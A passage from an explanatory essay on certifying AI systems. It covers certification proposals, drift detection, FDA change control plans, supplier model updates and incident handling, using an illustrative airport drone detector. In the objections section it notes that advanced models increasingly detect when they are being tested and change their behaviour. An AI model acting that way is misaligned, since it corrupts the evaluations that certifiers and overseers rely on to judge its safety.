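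Papakonstantinou and colleagues then rated ten existing instruments. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act scored well on assurance and on covering the system's whole life. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label rated "strong" as a signal to the market. The scores are the researchers' own, based on desk research. The market-signal rating is also a limited measure, because the Swiss label appears to be the one that people interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues criticised for not showing how often the AI is right.

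One proposal calls for tiered certification with comparable results, carried out by a certifier with no ties to the AI industry. The certifier would assess the deployed system instead of the model alone, and would require evidence of benefit as well as risk. To guard against capture, the proposal also calls for public-interest governance, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent verdicts. It cites SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data, as a precedent for adoption. No law required SOC 2, but large buyers began to insist on it.

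The argument about hidden quality and the demand to assess deployed systems are both convincing. The market mechanism suits high-consequence uses less well, because passengers do not choose an airport for its drone detector, and the airport that buys the detector would bear only part of the loss from a collision. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that certification may change little if buyers care more about price, and they want procurement rules, insurers and regulators to take certification into account. The authority should allow the detector to operate only with a certificate.

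Evidence of benefit is also harder to get than they suggest. In the airport example, the system prevents about 800 collisions per century across 1,000 airports, which is less than one per airport. No single airport's records would show the benefit, so the certifier would have to calculate it from tests.

### Objections and replies

Some critics say certification needs measurements that do not exist yet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI companies already produce test results, monitoring logs, red-team reports and incident records, so certifiers mainly need to standardise and verify them. Entry-level certificates could rely on this evidence, and higher tiers could require more as methods improve.

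The reply works for a narrow system such as the drone detector, whose miss rate an independent tester can measure in a few months. It is weaker for general-purpose models. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves warn that advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and a certifier who standardises such results will also standardise their errors. Some properties of the detector cannot be measured either, such as how completely its training data cover the world. A certifier can list what nobody has measured and refuse to certify the uses that depend on it. If nobody has measured the rate of the worst harm, the certifier should refuse a certificate at every tier.

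Others object that binding law is more legitimate than a private scheme, because elected legislators answer to the public and can enforce their decisions. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree about the authority of law and see certification as an addition to it. The law sets minimum requirements, standards specify them in technical detail, and certifiers check products against the standards. Certification can also start sooner. In June 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems against goals set by the state.

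The EU's postponed deadlines support the point about speed, but they also show how much the law depends on unelected technical committees. The AI Act's main safety obligations had to wait for these committees even after legislators had finished the Act. In aviation, EUROCAE lists chairs from Airbus and Thales for the group that writes ED-324. Such companies have knowledge the committee needs, but they also have an interest in standards they can meet. Leaving the standards to these committees is therefore acceptable only if a public authority sets the tolerable rate itself.

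A third objection is that checklists displace judgement. An assessor with 200 boxes to tick may never ask whether the system is safe, and a company may stop improving once every box is ticked. The Nimrod's safety case shows that this danger is real. But judgement without a checklist can also fail. Leveson found that certifiers differ greatly in how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and an expert can forget to ask about the low sun.

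A fixed list can also protect judgement if it includes a rule for what to do when the evidence is insufficient. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tried this on the design of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but a test Tan had specified beforehand did not give sufficient evidence that the calculation was detailed enough to rely on. Under the rules, the favourable stresses could not count as a pass, and the question went to an engineer. This was a single demonstration by the framework's own designer, and Tan notes that an engineer's recorded approval does not prove the result correct.

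The example airport's certificate could work the same way. The certifier would have to mark drizzle, which was not tested, as "undecided", however good the other results were. The authority's director of safety would then either exclude rain or accept the risk in writing, with reasons.

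## Keeping the certificate valid when the model or the world changes

The certificate for the illustrative airport describes version 3.0 of the drone warning system, tested against the drones on sale at the time. It can go out of date if someone alters the system, for instance by retraining the model. It can also go out of date if the system stays the same while its surroundings change, because hobbyists buy a new kind of drone or a builder puts up a hangar behind the runway. Engineers call the second case drift. Drift is harder to manage because it happens without anyone deciding on it, so nobody thinks to tell the certifier.

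### Noticing drift

The airport can look for drift in the model's inputs, in its outputs and in what happens afterwards. Inputs are the easiest to watch because they arrive constantly and need no labels. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks inputs for drift, tested on records from two hospitals. The software compares a new batch of patients with a reference group from the first hospital on 34 measurements and scores how much they differ. With 25 patients in a batch, a batch from the second hospital scored higher than one from the first 82 percent of the time. With 100 patients, it always did. At a threshold fixed beforehand, the software needed batches of 500 to catch every batch from the second hospital, and it raised no false alarms.

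The airport's camera tracks about 270 objects a day, enough to fill a batch of 500 in two days, so the score would probably detect a dirty lens within a week. It would not detect a new type of drone, because drones appear on average only once in every ten batches. Afdideh and colleagues also point out that their score detects only changes in the inputs, not changes in the right answer, so a drone built to look and fly like a gull would pass as an ordinary input.

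Outputs are nearly as easy to count. The system raises about 43 alarms a month, and a drop to 22 would be hard to explain by chance. It might mean that the gulls have migrated or that the detector is losing sensitivity, so someone has to find out which.

Only outcomes show directly whether the system still works, and they often become known late or never. A missed cancer may take a year or more to appear, and a missed drone that hits nothing usually leaves no trace. The usual technical measures, such as memory use, can also stay normal while a model's performance declines (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*).

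### How long the airport would need

If the illustrative system's miss rate rises from 0.5 percent, the most the authority allows, to 5 percent, the expected collision rate rises tenfold, to one every 1,000 years. With 20 drones a year, the system then misses one a year instead of one every ten years.

One known miss is weak evidence, because a system at the limit has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one miss in any year. So suppose the airport investigates after two. At a 5 percent miss rate, it takes 93 drones to have a 95 percent chance of two misses:

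| Source of evidence | Drones a year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Real drones at one airport, if staff learn of every miss | 20 | 4.7 years |
| The same, if staff learn of half the misses | 20 | 9.4 years |
| Five staged flights a week at one airport | 260 | 19 weeks |
| Real drones at 50 airports, if staff learn of every miss | 1,000 | 5 weeks |

A system whose miss rate was still 0.5 percent would miss two or more of 93 drones about 8 percent of the time, so the airport would occasionally investigate a system that hadn't become less accurate.

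The airport needs both staged flights and reports from other sites. Staged flights reveal local problems, such as the new hangar, but they test only the drones the airport owns. Pooled reports can reveal a new drone type that defeats the system everywhere, but they hide local problems. If the miss rate at one of the 50 airports rose from 0.5 to 5 percent, the pooled rate would rise only to 0.59 percent. Each site also has to report how many drones it detected, because the miss rate can't be calculated from misses alone.

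Five of these flights a week would close the runway about 260 extra times a year, half as many again as the false alarms do, unless a supervisor steps in before the controller stops traffic.

A change in the number of drones is much easier to spot. The draft certificate lapses if the airport counts more than 30 drones in 12 months. If the true average doubled from 20 to 40 a year, the count would pass 30 within a year about 94 percent of the time.

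### Sorting changes in advance

Most safety standards already require manufacturers to control versions and to retest and recertify a system after changes, according to the National Academies committee. The committee expects these rules will have to expand for machine learning, because models may need regular updates.

The draft certificate lapses at once if anyone changes the software, camera or radar. That rule is simple, but a developer who found a security hole would have to leave it open or shut the system down. A more practical certificate would sort changes beforehand, perhaps like this:

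| What the airport must do | Illustrative changes |
|---|---|
| Log the change | An identical replacement for the controller's screen; more frequent lens cleaning |
| Notify the authority and send test results | A security patch that leaves the verdicts on 10,000 stored recordings unchanged; retraining under a plan the authority has approved |
| Apply for a new certificate | A different camera; use at night; a new alarm threshold; any other retraining |

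The amount of code changed is a poor guide to which row applies. For example, changing the alarm threshold alters only one value but can multiply the number of misses.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that test results for one trained model do not describe the next version, so a claim about a system that its developer keeps retraining has to be about the training recipe. The airport could test every new version instead, but each test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. To keep the chance of any bad version passing to 5 percent over 20 updates, each update would need 1,196 flights without a miss, instead of the 598 needed for a single test.

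*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for a related problem, in which an AI system judges one study after another while its procedure keeps changing. The theory is meant to limit how often the system wrongly takes a consequential action, such as declaring two drugs equivalent. The system can also defer to a human expert, which is a sensible option when an update has borderline results.

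### Predetermined change control plans

American medical regulation has the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, so significant changes generally need a new application. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in the original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and reissued it in August 2025. The plans are optional and have three parts:

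- The description of modifications lists a few specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use.
- The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against criteria fixed beforehand, release the update and monitor it.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

In a January 2025 presentation, the FDA used the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan lets the manufacturer make the system faster if its accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer needs no new application for a retrained version that is 20 percent faster and equally accurate, but it does need one for a version that works with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not mention dosing. The FDA recommends that manufacturers record any update that fails its criteria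 and not release it. Under the 2024 text, a device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law if its manufacturer departs from the plan, and the FDA can have it seized.

At least one manufacturer has used its plan to update a diagnostic model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. On patients whose data the developers had not used for training, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

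Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. For only 72 percent of these plans did public documents cover all four elements the researchers looked for, including how users would learn of changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for devices authorised in 2024, 28 of 168, or about 17 percent. Those 28 plans could all be among the 43, so the two studies may differ mainly in which devices they counted.

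A plan can also permit a slow decline. If each update may be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could raise the drone system's miss rate from 0.5 to 1 percent. Comparing every version with the same fixed reference prevents this. Afdideh and colleagues built such a comparison into their software, which sorts retrained models into approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. In a trial on sepsis prediction, one candidate found 70.2 percent of cases. That was above the minimum but more than 1.5 points below the original model's 72.3 percent, so the software sent it for clinical review. Yet the software approved the next candidate, which found only 69.7 percent, and a certifier would want an explanation. The thresholds were illustrative, and the researchers created most of the difficult cases.

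Under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider defined in advance also don't require a new conformity assessment. But the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, so European manufacturers can't yet be sure which updates they may release without one.

### When a supplier changes the model

The developer of the drone detector controls its own model, but many newer products depend on a general-purpose model that another company runs and can change at any time. One is the product, discussed earlier, that turns a pharmacist's dictated dose into an entry on a form. Suppose the supplier updates the model overnight, and it now misplaces the decimal point in one dictation in 1,000. If the product's maker tested 200 new dictations every night, it would have an 18 percent chance of catching the fault on the first night. A 95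 percent chance would require testing about 3,000.

The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The options for handling a change range from a record in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer would remain responsible for evaluating the finished device. The FDA also asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to suppliers' updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with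 the FDA, including commitments to announce updates. The agency has received more than 500 comments, which express competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

For a high-consequence use, the certificate should name the exact model version, and the contract should stop the supplier from changing it without notice. The supplier may still retire that version. If the supplier gives three months' notice and recertification takes six, pharmacists will have to type doses by hand for three months, so the certifier should check beforehand that they can do this. A manufacturer that holds its own copy of the model avoids this problem but must fix any security flaws itself.

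### Incidents, suspension and withdrawal

Incident reports reveal sudden failures better than gradual ones. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a slow loss of accuracy, because no single event is reportable. The airport should therefore send the authority its monthly counts and staged-flight results as well as reports of known misses.

Of the 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 were involved in 182 recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That share partly reflects how new many of the devices were, but it is still a good reason to monitor devices most closely in their first year.

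One well-documented suspension involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software, and in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

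The whole fleet had the same fault, and an ordinary crash rate would not have revealed it. The regulator also relied at first on the company's account. At the airport, recordings of every incident should go to the authority automatically, so the developer cannot choose which parts the authority sees.

California could suspend the taxis at little risk because people had other ways to travel. The airport's fallback, however, is lookouts who miss 40 percent of drones, so switching off a system that misses 5 percent would multiply the misses by eight. The authority should leave the system on, post lookouts all day and limit traffic until somebody finds the cause. Switching it off makes sense if it has become worse than the lookouts or its false alarms have become dangerous. The authority should withdraw the certificate permanently if the developer falsified evidence or cannot bring the system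 back within the limit.

An expiry date means the model is retested even if nobody has noticed a change. At the yearly renewal, the tester should fly drones that have come onto the market since the last test. The page that the public seal links to should show any change in the certificate's status the same day.

### Continuous assurance and its critics

Some researchers want to replace occasional tests with continuous assurance, in which the safety argument is regularly updated with evidence from daily use. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to aviation's existing process. It draws on standards and interviews with experts, and finds that guidance for systems already in service is vague or left to developers and operators. The proposal is conceptual, and most of the field is at a similar stage. Nirujan and colleagues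 reviewed 44 studies and found that few had tested their tools in realistic operation. The tools rarely linked a monitor's warning to a responsible person and to the evidence a regulator would need.

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for more monitoring. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports the trade, because a study before approval covers only one version and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, but it is right about the limits of a single study. The trade is reasonable where harm is mild and errors show up quickly, as with Utah's acne prescriptions. It would be reckless at the airport, where a tenfold increase in misses would take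 almost five years to detect from real drones.

Critics can also object that a certificate provides no assurance if it is constantly revised. A controller who trained on version 3.0 may be using version 3.6, and the director of safety may have approved a system that is no longer in use. If the developer can revise the limit or the test along with the model, the certificate will stay valid however the model changes. But refusing all revisions is also dangerous, because the airport can change so much that the certificate no longer describes it.

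The permitted use, the tolerable rate and the reference version should stay fixed until the authority publicly reopens them. The model may change under an approved plan, but each version should have a separate entry on the certificate, with its test results and the name of the person who accepted it. The authority could also cap the number of updates, for example at two a year, not counting security patches. At five staged flights a week, each version would get about 130 flights before the next replaced it, enough for a good chance of exposing a 5 percent miss rate.
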